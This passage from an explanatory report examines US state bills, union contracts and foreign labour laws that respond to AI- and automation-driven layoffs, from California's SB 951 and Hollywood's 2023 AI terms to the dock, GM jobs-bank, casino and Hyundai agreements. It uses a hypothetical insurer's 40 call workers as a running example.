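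The third important change would raise the maximum penalty for failing to give notice from 60 to 90 days' back pay and benefits for each worker. If the insurer had dismissed its whole call team without notice, it would have avoided about $510,000 in wages and $200,000 in course fees. Under the original text it would have owed at most about $340,000 in back pay, so ignoring the law would have saved it $370,000 before any fine. Under the amended text it would save only the $200,000 in course fees.

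Whether a fine would wipe out that saving depends on how the state counts violations. The bill allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If the missing notice counts as one violation, the insurer still saves money, but if it counts as one for each of the 40 workers, the fine could reach $400,000. News reports assumed a violation for each worker, but the bill doesn't specify this. An employer that broke the law would also lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, and the commissioner would put its name on a public list.

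The back pay and the fine apply only when a firm fails to give notice. If the insurer gave notice and paid wages for 90 days without ever offering a course, it would lose its state grants and the attorney general could sue it, but the bill sets no dollar amount for the missing training. This is a serious weakness, because the training is the bill's main novelty.

A house committee heard the bill but took no action, according to the Minnesota House's *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss*. Its house sponsor, the Democrat David Gottfried, said he wanted to put guardrails on the use of AI without regulating the technology itself. Isaac Schultz, a Republican, agreed to work with him but urged a "measure twice, cut once" approach. In the senate, the labor committee approved the amended text on 7 April and sent it to the committee on state and local government, the last step on the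 official record. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill.

Gottfried told HR Dive (2026) that some employers already do what the bill would require, and that it was meant to protect workers from "bad or irresponsible ones". This is a reasonable argument for a minimum standard, and it suggests that at least some firms can bear the cost. But those firms can choose to retrain workers only when it pays off, while the bill would apply to every displaced worker.

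### How California's bill shrank

A more modest bill became law in California after losing most of its strongest provisions. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill, SB 951, on 2 February 2026, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The first version would have required 90 days' notice before AI-driven layoffs of 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce. It would also have let workers at firms with at least 100 employees bid for other openings in the company, according to *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

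The table follows the bill from its first senate hearing to the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September.

| Provision | April | Late June | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Layoffs covered | 25 workers or 25% of staff | 50 workers | 50 workers |
| First claim on other jobs in the firm | Yes, at larger firms | Yes, at larger firms | No |
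| Dismissal during the notice period | Banned at larger firms | Only for good cause | No special rule |
| Notice mentions any available retraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice when AI permanently ends hiring for a job | Yes | Yes | No, one state report instead |

Even the April version of the bill did not require retraining. Employers only had to state in the notice whether retraining was available, and they could lawfully say it was not. Giving workers first claim on openings was closer to a duty to redeploy them. Under that version, the insurer's 40 call workers in California would have had 90 days' notice and the first chance at its 15 vacancies. Under the signed law they get neither, because a layoff of 40 is below the Cal-WARN threshold.

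The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of employers against the bill. In April the Chamber added it to a list of costly proposals (CalChamber, 2026), and its president, Jennifer Barrera, said the AI bills on the list would "worsen the state's affordability crisis". The coalition made better arguments in its detailed objections, which the senate labor committee's analysis summarised.

One objection was that the bill covered too much. It counted independent contractors, and an employer might have to announce a mass displacement even if every worker whose position disappeared moved to a new one. Minnesota's exemption addresses the same problem. Another objection was that a firm could not dismiss a worker for misconduct during the 90 days. The committee's staff raised the same point, and the June version allowed dismissal for "reasonable and substantiated cause".

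The Chamber also objected that notices would reveal trade secrets and supplier relationships. The signed law requires notices to give the category or type of AI system, but not the company that made it. The coalition called the right to bid for other jobs vague and said it turned a law about notice into one about keeping and rehiring workers. The second claim is accurate, though the unions would regard that as the purpose of the provision. The coalition also argued that the rule would make it harder to hire people with the specialised skills that new technology requires.

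Public employers objected more specifically that the same right would conflict with the lists school districts already keep of laid-off staff, who have 39 months to return to the same kind of job in order of seniority. A worker displaced by AI could have jumped ahead of a colleague who lost her job in a budget cut. Any duty to redeploy workers that applies only to automation has this problem, because priority would depend on why people lost their jobs. A duty covering every redundancy, as in France or Germany, avoids it.

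The largest change came on 1 July, when Reyes agreed to fold the layoff provisions into Cal-WARN, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). This removed both the right of first bid and the protection from dismissal. The committee mainly wanted to avoid giving some employers different obligations under two overlapping laws. At the same hearing, it broadened the bill to cover more layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, had objected that layoffs "caused in whole" by AI are almost impossible to identify. The committee agreed and changed the wording to "in whole or in substantial part".

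In August lawmakers also dropped the requirement to report when AI permanently ends hiring for a job. This leaves a gap in the state's data, because layoff notices don't cover firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave. Instead, the Employment Development Department will write a report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, which may recommend such a requirement.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 56 votes to 15 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the Chamber still opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The Chamber had also argued that the legislature should wait for a review of Cal-WARN that Newsom had ordered in May. Newsom's record may have mattered more than these arguments. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have lengthened Cal-WARN notice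 to 90 days for all mass layoffs, so he was unlikely to sign SB 951 with its original notice period.

Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must add four things to a layoff notice when automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs: the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to automation; the functions it will automate; the type of technology; and a line at the top stating that the notice is for a technology displacement. The state will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter. SB 951 creates no new penalty for leaving the AI details out of a notice that is otherwise complete.

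### New Jersey, New York and Congress

New Jersey's bill, S 4458 in the senate and A 5316 in the assembly, relies more on money than on duties. MultiState's August 2026 survey, *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, reports that the bill would require 90 days' notice when AI leads to about 25 or more layoffs, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee. The insurer would owe at most $120,000 for its 40 workers, far less than the $510,000 in wages for the notice period, so the penalty alone would not persuade a firm in a hurry to wait.

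The bill would also give people displaced by AI an extra 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and would offer a tax credit of up to $750,000 to employers that adopt AI while keeping the same number of staff. Andrew Zwicker sponsored the bill, and Bergeron (2026), in *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*, summed up its approach as making companies report cuts and rewarding them for retraining. The maximum credit equals a year's wages for 14 of the insurer's 40 call staff. It would not cover the cost of keeping all of them in their old jobs, but it might cover training them if the insurer had other work for them.

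New York's legislature has passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would produce much better data than layoff notices can. Each March, every business in the state that is publicly traded or has more than 50 employees would report to the labour department. It would estimate how many people AI had displaced or left with fewer hours, how many people the firm had hired because of AI, and how many vacant positions it had decided not to fill because of AI. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) sets no minimum number of layoffs, so the insurer would have to report its 40 even if it simply stopped replacing people who left.

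A business that failed to report would face a fine of up to $500 a day, but the commissioner would have to reduce or waive it if the business corrected the failure within 90 days. The bill doesn't require notice, training or redeployment. One of its sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey, called it "a starting point", and her office presented the data in a press release as a guide to where the state should invest in training.

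The senate gave the bill final passage on 4 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 4 September, when a local news site published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). No signature or veto had been publicly reported by late November, but the bill could still become law, because New York governors often act on bills from the June session only in December.

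A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would collect similar information nationally by requiring large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. Proposals to count job losses attract bipartisan support more easily than proposals about who should pay for them.

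On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News. Unlike the New Jersey bill, it would not require anyone to decide whether AI took each claimant's job. But if AI displaced people gradually while other firms kept hiring, the jobless rate might never jump, and the insurer's call staff would get no extra weeks of benefits.

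### Disclosure without retraining

By early December 2026, New York and California had both adopted rules requiring employers to disclose AI's role in large layoffs, but no state had enacted a duty to retrain. New York's labour department made the change by adding a question to its existing form, which required no new statute. Pennsylvania and Illinois were considering disclosure bills, and Connecticut had ordered a study of AI's effects on its workforce, including ways to track layoffs. Of the proposals in MultiState's survey, only Minnesota's would give displaced workers a right to retraining from their employer.

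Disclosure costs the state little: the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that running a broader version of that bill would cost $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year after that. Disclosure also lets both sides put off the harder argument over what else firms should have to do. The union federation told legislators that SB 951 was a "small, but crucial first step" and that policy should follow from the data. That plan depends on employers giving honest reasons for layoffs, and New York's form has so far produced no useful data.

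California leaves retraining mainly to public programmes. A Cal-WARN notice must disclose whether the employer will arrange services for the workers through the local workforce board or another organisation. An employer that chooses to arrange services has 30 days to do so, but it can instead state that it will arrange none. In May 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to review training programmes, severance and the Cal-WARN Act. According to the assembly committee's analysis, the order commissions several studies but does not empower workers.

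For a few occupations, though, California has gone further than any duty to retrain would. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists three other laws that Newsom signed in September. One prohibits the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and another requires public school employees to be people. The third requires businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request. If that law covers the insurer, the company would have to keep some of its call staff, or pay another firm's, however well its AI system worked.

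## What did the Hollywood strikes win on AI?

Unions can win protections by contract that lawmakers have not enacted, and two Hollywood strikes in 2023 produced the best-known American contracts on AI. The contracts set rules on how studios use AI, who gets credit, whose consent studios need and what they must pay, but they do not require studios to retrain anyone.

### The two strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, and stayed out for 148 days. The Guild was negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents studios and streaming services. The writers wanted better pay and larger writing staffs, and they feared that studios would use AI to generate scripts and pay writers a small fee to fix them. According to the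 law firm McGuireWoods, the Guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. The Guild says the studios rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about new technology.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and other performers, struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November. Its sharpest dispute over AI concerned background actors, who fill crowds and streets. When the union called the strike, its chief negotiator said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios called this false and said their offer let them use a scan only in the film for which they had hired the actor, with any other use requiring the actor's consent and a further payment.

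### What a studio pays when AI writes the first draft

The writers' AI terms are in Article 72 of their contract, which the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023) prints in full. Under the contract, only a person can be a writer, so text from an AI system is not "literary material", the term for the stories and scripts that earn writers fees and credits. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text must tell her so and pay her as if she had started from scratch.

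If a studio uses AI to produce the story for an hour-long network drama and hires a writer to turn it into a script, it owes the writer the minimum for story and script together, which was $46,759 in 2025, according to a WGA contract summary. If another person had written the story, the studio would owe the writer only for the script. The AI story also cannot reduce the writer's credit, which determines residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work.

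A studio therefore saves nothing on the writer's fee by generating the first draft with AI, and that kind of saving was why firms automated in the economic models described earlier. The protection is weaker for television writers on weekly pay, because a studio could hire them for fewer weeks if AI speeds up the work. Staffing rules elsewhere in the contract cover part of this gap. On many expensive streaming series, the studio must keep two writers, besides the head writer or "showrunner", for at least 20 weeks of production, or for all of production if that is shorter. Software cannot fill either place because it doesn't count as a writer. These rules probably protect more jobs than Article 72 does.

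A studio cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require the use of one that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent. Article 72 of the writers' contract leaves open whether studios may train AI on scripts. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that it only reserves the writers' right to argue that such training breaks the law or the contract.

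*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argued that the contract's wording on AI protects studios as much as writers. This is a fair point, because the US Copyright Office does not register text written entirely by a machine, so a studio that wants to own its scripts needs a human author anyway. Grindley's *A Pyrrhic Victory?* observes that the contract tries to curtail AI while implicitly assuming that studios will use it. The Guild had asked for a ban on AI writing but settled for rules that make AI first drafts unprofitable.

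### What a producer owes a scanned background actor

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) regulates digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A producer who wants to scan a background actor normally has to tell her at least 48 hours ahead and get her signed consent. If she is already working that day, the scan counts as working time and she gets no separate fee.

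| What the producer does | Her consent | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Scans her on a day when she has no other work | Needed | $200 |
| Puts her replica in a new crowd scene in the same film | Needed | None |
| Gives her replica a principal role that would have taken her three days | Needed | $3,600, plus any residuals |
| Uses her replica for a day's work in a sequel | Needed again, after the first hiring | $200 |

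The protection is weakest in the second row. The contract sets no fee for adding a background actor's replica to another crowd scene in the same film, even though that scene might have given her another day's work. It does bar producers from using replicas to "circumvent" hiring her, or to replace any of the background actors they must hire on union terms for a scene. Once they have hired that required number, producers can fill the rest of the crowd with replicas.

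If the producer breaks these rules, an arbitrator can award the performer money but cannot order the producer to cut the scene. The final terms on sequels match what the studios said they had offered in July. If their account was accurate, the strike won less on this point than the union's warnings suggested.

Actors in principal roles have similar rights, though the producer estimates how many days they would have needed to do their replicas' work themselves. They get nothing extra if their salary would have covered those days. An actor hired for a major role in a one-hour television episode might work three days and have a replica do the equivalent of three more for no extra pay.

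Some performers thought the consent rules were weak because a producer can put the consent form in the hiring paperwork. A star can refuse to sign, but a background actor who refuses may lose the job to someone who signs. The rule on sequels avoids this problem by forbidding the producer to ask for consent at the time of hiring. Members approved the contract in December 2023 with 78 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 38 percent.

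### Performers who do not exist

A "synthetic performer" is an AI-generated character who looks human but is not recognisable as any real person. Under the 2023 contract, a producer that uses one in a role a human would have played must notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". This duty to bargain is weak, because the union can ask for money but has no right to block the character, and the words "if any" allow for a payment of zero. A producer must also get a real actor's consent if its prompt names the actor and one of their facial features, and that feature is recognisable in the result.

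Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, criticised this clause as permission to replace actors. But the previous contract had no clause on synthetic performers, so rejecting the new contract would not have banned them.

### Why the contracts leave out retraining

Neither union's AI terms require studios to retrain workers. The writers' contract does fund one training programme, which teaches television writers to become showrunners, but it helps working writers advance and is unrelated to displacement. Under the new agreement published by the WGA (2026), the studios will contribute $1,075,000 to the programme over four years. By comparison, they agreed to $280 million in new contributions to the writers' health fund.

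A duty to retrain assumes that an employer has a lasting job to end and perhaps another to offer. Producers hire background actors by the day and screenwriters by the script. When AI takes over their work, they get fewer offers instead of being dismissed, so a rule that applies only to dismissals would almost never help them. A studio also has little reason to train a writer whose next job may be with a rival, which is the problem Becker described with general skills.

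The unions therefore bargained over the terms of each project. They could charge for consent because AI needs something their members supply, such as a face, a voice or a script. The insurer's call staff have less to bargain with, unless the insurer wants to copy their voices or train a system on their calls.

If Hollywood unions wanted retraining, an industry-wide fund would suit them better than a duty on each employer. Studios already pay a percentage of writers' earnings into the health fund, which covers writers as they move between employers, and they could pay for courses the same way. Unions in industries with steadier jobs have bargained for retraining, as the next section explains.

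### Video games and the 2026 renewals

Video game performers, whom SAG-AFTRA also represents, held out longest over AI. After settling most other issues with major game companies, they went on strike in July 2024 for almost eleven months. Members ratified the agreement in July 2025, and *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) announced the release of its full text the following January. The agreement requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and to disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep generating new lines in the strikers' voices.

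The film and television contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and both unions settled without striking. The writers kept all their 2023 terms on AI and added one. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available commercial AI system on its writers' scripts, it must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any". The studio does not have to share the money, and the rule does not cover AI systems the studio trains itself.

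The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the Guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the new terms as being about transparency and notice. Notice has some value, because writers have to know this income exists before they can claim a share of it.

The actors gained more. In September 2025, a production company had made the subject less abstract by promoting an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood. According to the union's statement in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declared that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals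 Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that this declaration is in a memorandum of understanding, and that the contract also adds new limits on digital replicas.

A declared intention is weaker than a ban, and a producer can easily argue that a synthetic performer adds value. Still, the 2023 clause let the union bargain only over payment, while the new wording gives it grounds to ask why a producer needs a synthetic performer.

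About 91.42 percent of returned ballots favoured the deal, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). But only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), so the result shows little active opposition rather than wide enthusiasm. Members also ratified new television animation contracts in October, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

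All of these 2026 contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios asked SAG-AFTRA for the extra year to make the industry more stable. The actors' AI terms will therefore stay in force until mid-2030 unless the two sides reopen them, which is a long time given how quickly the technology is improving.

### Disputes and jobs since 2023

Neither union appears to have announced an arbitration award under the 2023 AI clauses. Perhaps the studios are complying, but violations would be hard to detect. A writer may be unable to tell an undisclosed AI outline from a human one, and an actor cannot know about a role that a producer never offered to anyone. Unions and employers also settle many grievances privately, and their meetings about the studios' AI plans can be confidential.

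A dispute during the video game strike showed that consent for an AI voice can protect a performer's family but not the actors who might otherwise have imitated the voice. In May 2025, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader character who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to it. SAG-AFTRA still filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, alleging that the company had not bargained over replacing human performers.

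The conflict over training AI on writers' work has moved mostly to the courts. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies and urged them to stop AI companies from using writers' work without permission. In October 2026 it backed The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, to 1,819, by the Guild's count. AI is an unlikely cause. Strikes had shut down production for much of 2023, streaming services were ordering fewer series after years of rapid growth, and producers were moving work to countries with generous tax credits.

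In 2026 the Guild still blamed an "industry contraction" for the loss of jobs and the strain on its health fund. AI may have made the contraction worse, since the programs are now far better than in 2023, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Article 72 could not have prevented most of these job losses, because it protects the fees and credit of writers a studio hires but does not require the studio to make a show.

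## What have other unions won on automation?

Unions whose members hold steady jobs have often made a more direct deal than Hollywood's unions, letting the employer automate in return for paying, warning or retraining the workers who lose out. American dockworkers and car workers made such deals decades ago, so the results are known. Casino staff, other dockworkers and Korean car workers have made similar deals more recently.

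| Agreement | What the employer got | What workers got | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Freedom to use machines and smaller crews | Pay guarantee and early pensions | Down 10% in ten years |
| General Motors, 1984 | Freedom to bring in robots | Nearly full pay after a job ended | Up to 8,000 workers in the scheme at its peak; ended in 2009 |
| Las Vegas casinos, 2023 | No strike; new technology after notice | Six months' notice, training, severance | No published count |
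| East Coast docks, 2025 | Semi-automated cranes, on conditions | Ban on full automation; jobs tied to new cranes | Too early to tell |
| Hyundai, 2026 | No job guarantee to limit its robots | Information and 500 new hires | Robots due from 2028 |

### The West Coast docks

In the 1950s, crews loaded most ships piece by piece. Union rules on the West Coast capped the weight of each hoisted load, made longshoremen handle some cargo twice and set the size of each crew. Port employers wanted to drop these rules so they could use forklifts and containers. In October 1960 they settled with the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (Pacific Maritime Association, 1960).

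Employers could now change their methods, use labour-saving machines and hire only the men they needed. They had to discuss crew sizes for new methods with the union, but if the talks failed they could set the size themselves and leave the dispute to arbitration. In return, they paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, about $310 a year for each of the 16,002 registered workers.

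The fund guaranteed minimum weekly pay and financed early retirement. It made up lost pay only when new methods had reduced the work, not when trade slumped. Payments would shrink if the money ran short. The fund covered only men who were already fully registered, not later recruits. The employers did not promise any retraining.

By 1970 the registered workforce had fallen by 10 percent, to 14,381, while productivity had more than doubled. These figures come from Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), which draws on a history by Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967. Fairley wrote that the employers had not laid anyone off. On the East and Gulf coasts, where the union resisted new work rules for longer, the number of longshoremen fell by 35 percent.

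The comparison probably makes the 1960 deal look better than it was. Growing trade with Asia brought West Coast ports extra work that had nothing to do with the contract, and New York's longshoremen also won a guaranteed annual income in the 1960s.

West Coast workers also complained that employers were working them harder instead of buying machines. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco local history site FoundSF, calls the deal a submission to "speed-up" that split the workforce into new ranks. By 1963 the union was demanding faster mechanization, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches. Longshoremen had good reason to want machines to do the heaviest lifting because their pay was secure.

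The two sides made the same kind of deal again in 2008, when the union let employers automate whole terminals in return for better benefits. Its members kept the pay guarantee and the right to maintain and repair the new equipment. The West Coast has 16,055 registered workers today, almost exactly as many as in 1960, and they earn $243,000 a year on average, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The employers also cite a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as fast at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. That does not prove that automation creates work, because an automated terminal may take cargo from nearby terminals.

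### General Motors' jobs bank

In 1984 the United Auto Workers (UAW) expected robots to replace many of its members. According to Russo, in *Killing Jobs with "Cooperation"*, someone leaked a document by GM's head of industrial relations before that year's talks, and the union's president said it supported "many of our worst suspicions". The union then agreed to let GM automate, and GM agreed to create a jobs bank. Ford and Chrysler made similar deals.

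According to WardsAuto, the bank guaranteed nearly full wages to workers who lost their jobs to higher productivity or a plant closure. They could stay in it, with no time limit, until GM found them work. Hegland (2006) wrote in *Breaking the Bank* that workers could volunteer in the community or take classes, among other options, and that some waited at the plant. Workers could use the time to retrain, but the guarantee did not require it.

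At its peak, GM's jobs bank held 7,000 to 8,000 people, according to The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. GM offered buyouts from 2006 to shrink it, and the 2007 contracts limited stays to about two years and restricted how many job offers a worker could refuse. In December 2008 the government made ending the bank a condition of $17.4 billion in rescue loans to GM and Chrysler. The 1,600 people still in GM's bank then received unemployment and company benefits worth about 72 percent of their wages, according to Workforce (2009).

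The scheme protected these workers' incomes for years but not the industry's jobs. UAW membership fell from a peak of 1.5 million to under 500,000 in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturing Employment*. Robots were only one cause. American carmakers were also losing sales to foreign-owned rivals with much lower labour costs.

The jobs bank had two flaws that the dock agreement avoided. The port employers paid a fixed sum, while GM's bill rose as its business shrank, because plant closures sent more people into the bank. The dock fund also supported men who were still working, whereas GM was paying people who might have found jobs elsewhere. Gerena, in *Grinding Gears*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, concluded that the security made the labour market less flexible.

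### Casinos in Las Vegas

The casino contracts come closest to requiring firms to retrain workers. In November 2023 the Culinary Union and its sister bartenders' union reached agreements with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn covering 40,000 workers, including housekeepers, cooks and servers. MGM agreed less than 24 hours before the strike deadline.

The Culinary union's contracts with Las Vegas casino companies require six months' notice of new technology, union involvement in choosing prototypes and vendors, and an offer of training to any worker the technology affects. Workers who still lose their jobs get $2,000 for each year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits. The union's leader, Ted Pappageorge, listed these terms in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023). He said in Bloomberg Government's *Las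 Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) that the notice rule in the Caesars deal specifically names AI and robotics.

If the insurer had signed this contract and its 40 call workers averaged five years of service, severance would cost it $400,000, equal to ten weeks of the wages it would save by automating. It would also have to offer training, and the six months' notice would delay the savings unless it gave notice while still testing the system. These costs are high enough to make the insurer plan ahead but far too low to stop it from automating. Because severance is a flat sum per year of service, it replaces the largest share of pay for the lowest-paid workers.

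Neither side seems to have published figures on how many people have used these rights. The union had also won notice, training and severance in MGM's previous contract, according to Meetings & Conventions' *Vegas Culinary Union Strikes Deal With MGM Resorts*. MGM accepted broader terms five years later, which it would have been unlikely to do if the earlier ones had badly hurt its business. Detroit's casino workers won their first contract language on technology the same month, according to the human-resources association SHRM.

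### Dockworkers and robots since 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, has sought to ban automation, while the ILWU allowed it in exchange for compensation. ILA members struck for three days in October 2024, returned after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and ratified a contract in February 2025. The contract bars fully automated equipment. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, which need a person for part of each move, but must hire union members to go with them.

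Importers and port operators object that such rules keep American ports slower and more expensive than those in Asia and Europe. But the employers signed and got labour peace until September 2030. Whether the rules save jobs will depend on how much cargo moves to other ports, and that may not be clear for years.

Hyundai Motor's Korean union sought a guarantee but did not get one. The group plans to put about 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on Hyundai and Kia production lines around the world, starting in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" in this year's wage talks, and that more than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike.

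The Hyundai strikes came to 60 hours per worker, including the first full-day stoppage in ten years, and reduced the company's output by an estimated 55,200 vehicles. In the August 2026 settlement, Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technologies. On jobs, the two sides agreed only to hold discussions as new businesses roll out, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. The new hires equal about 1.3 percent of the union's membership, and the reported terms don't stop the company from leaving other posts empty as people retire.

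Hyundai Motor union members accepted the deal with 61.55 percent of the vote, according to 미주헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). That report lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disputes, but not robots. Lee (2026), however, calls new technology a key obstacle in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. The union estimated the pay package at about 40 million won ($29,000) per member. Perhaps workers preferred immediate pay to a promise about robots that will first be used in a factory abroad.

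### What Korean unions may strike over

The Hyundai talks were the first under a law South Koreans call the Yellow Envelope Act, which passed in August 2025 and took effect on 10 March 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the act allows strikes over management decisions that affect working conditions and limits employers' claims for damages against strikers. If read broadly, it would let a union strike to keep robots out of a factory.

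The labour ministry rejected that reading on 3 September, nine days after the Hyundai settlement. Under its guidance, an employer does not have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI or automation. The lawyer Kim Sang-yu explains in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* (2026) that the employer must bargain over the consequences once a change in working conditions can be "objectively expected". The possibility of job cuts alone is not enough, but a plan to move from three shifts to two, or to transfer workers whose jobs are being cut, would count. The union could then demand talks on transfers and measures to protect jobs.

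*New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides* (Jung, 2026) reports that unions and employers both criticised the guidance. A union that has to wait for a staffing plan may find that the company has already bought the robots. Employers object that the guidance does not bind judges. An editorial in Financial News (2026) blames parliament for writing a vague phrase into the law and leaving the courts to decide what it means.

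### Canada's right to reopen a contract

Sections 51 to 55 of the Canada Labour Code give some unions a right to reopen a contract when technology threatens jobs. They cover federally regulated industries, such as banks, telephone companies, airlines, railways and ports, and apply only where a collective agreement is in force.

Suppose a Canadian telephone company wants an AI system to replace 40 unionised call staff. If the change is likely to affect the conditions or job security of a "significant number" of employees, the company must give the union 120 days' written notice, stating how many people it will affect and how. The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen the contract. If the Board agrees that the harm is likely to be substantial, the company cannot introduce the system until the two sides reach a deal or complete the steps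 required before a legal strike or lockout. This is a concession because Canadian unions normally cannot strike while a contract is running.

If the company doesn't give the notice, the Board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the company to take back displaced workers and reimburse their lost pay. The Code doesn't require training, but the union could demand it in the reopened talks.

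The rules do not apply if the company announced the change in time for the previous round of bargaining, or if the contract has its own procedure for settling such disputes. A union can also waive the rules in a contract that helps workers adjust to new technology, so an employer can in effect gain the freedom to automate by agreeing to a retraining clause.

Unions have rarely used the power to reopen a contract. There are few reported Board decisions, though there seems to be no public count of notices or of disputes settled before a decision. A change must affect a significant number of workers, so a company that automates a few jobs at a time may never reach the threshold. The definition of technological change refers to new "equipment or material", so a union might first have to argue that an AI service on a supplier's computers counts.

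### How many workers have a contract like this?

Contracts that name AI have spread to office work, but mostly in journalism. The news company Politico agreed with its union to give 60 days' notice of AI that would materially change journalists' work and to keep humans in charge of AI used in reporting. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms with AI-written live summaries of political events and a tool that generated reports for subscribers. The clause did not entitle anyone to retraining, but it gave the journalists a remedy when management ignored it. Staff at Australia's Commonwealth Bank got a remedy only after weeks of pressure.

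Most American office workers could not bring such a case because they don't belong to a union. In 2024 only 5.9 percent of private-sector workers were union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and in finance and insurance the share was between 1 and 2 percent. The agreements with the strongest terms cover ports, casinos and car plants, where a strike stops ships, closes restaurants or halts an assembly line within hours. When office workers strike, a company can more easily send their calls or paperwork to another office or, increasingly, to an AI system.

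Without a contract, the employer alone decides what to do with the gains from AI. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15 percent. A firm could use that gain to raise pay, shorten hours, serve more customers or cut staff. The insurer's 40 call workers have no union, so to get terms like those in Las Vegas they would have to form one and negotiate a contract. By then, the new system would probably have been answering the phones for a long time.

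## Does retraining help displaced workers?

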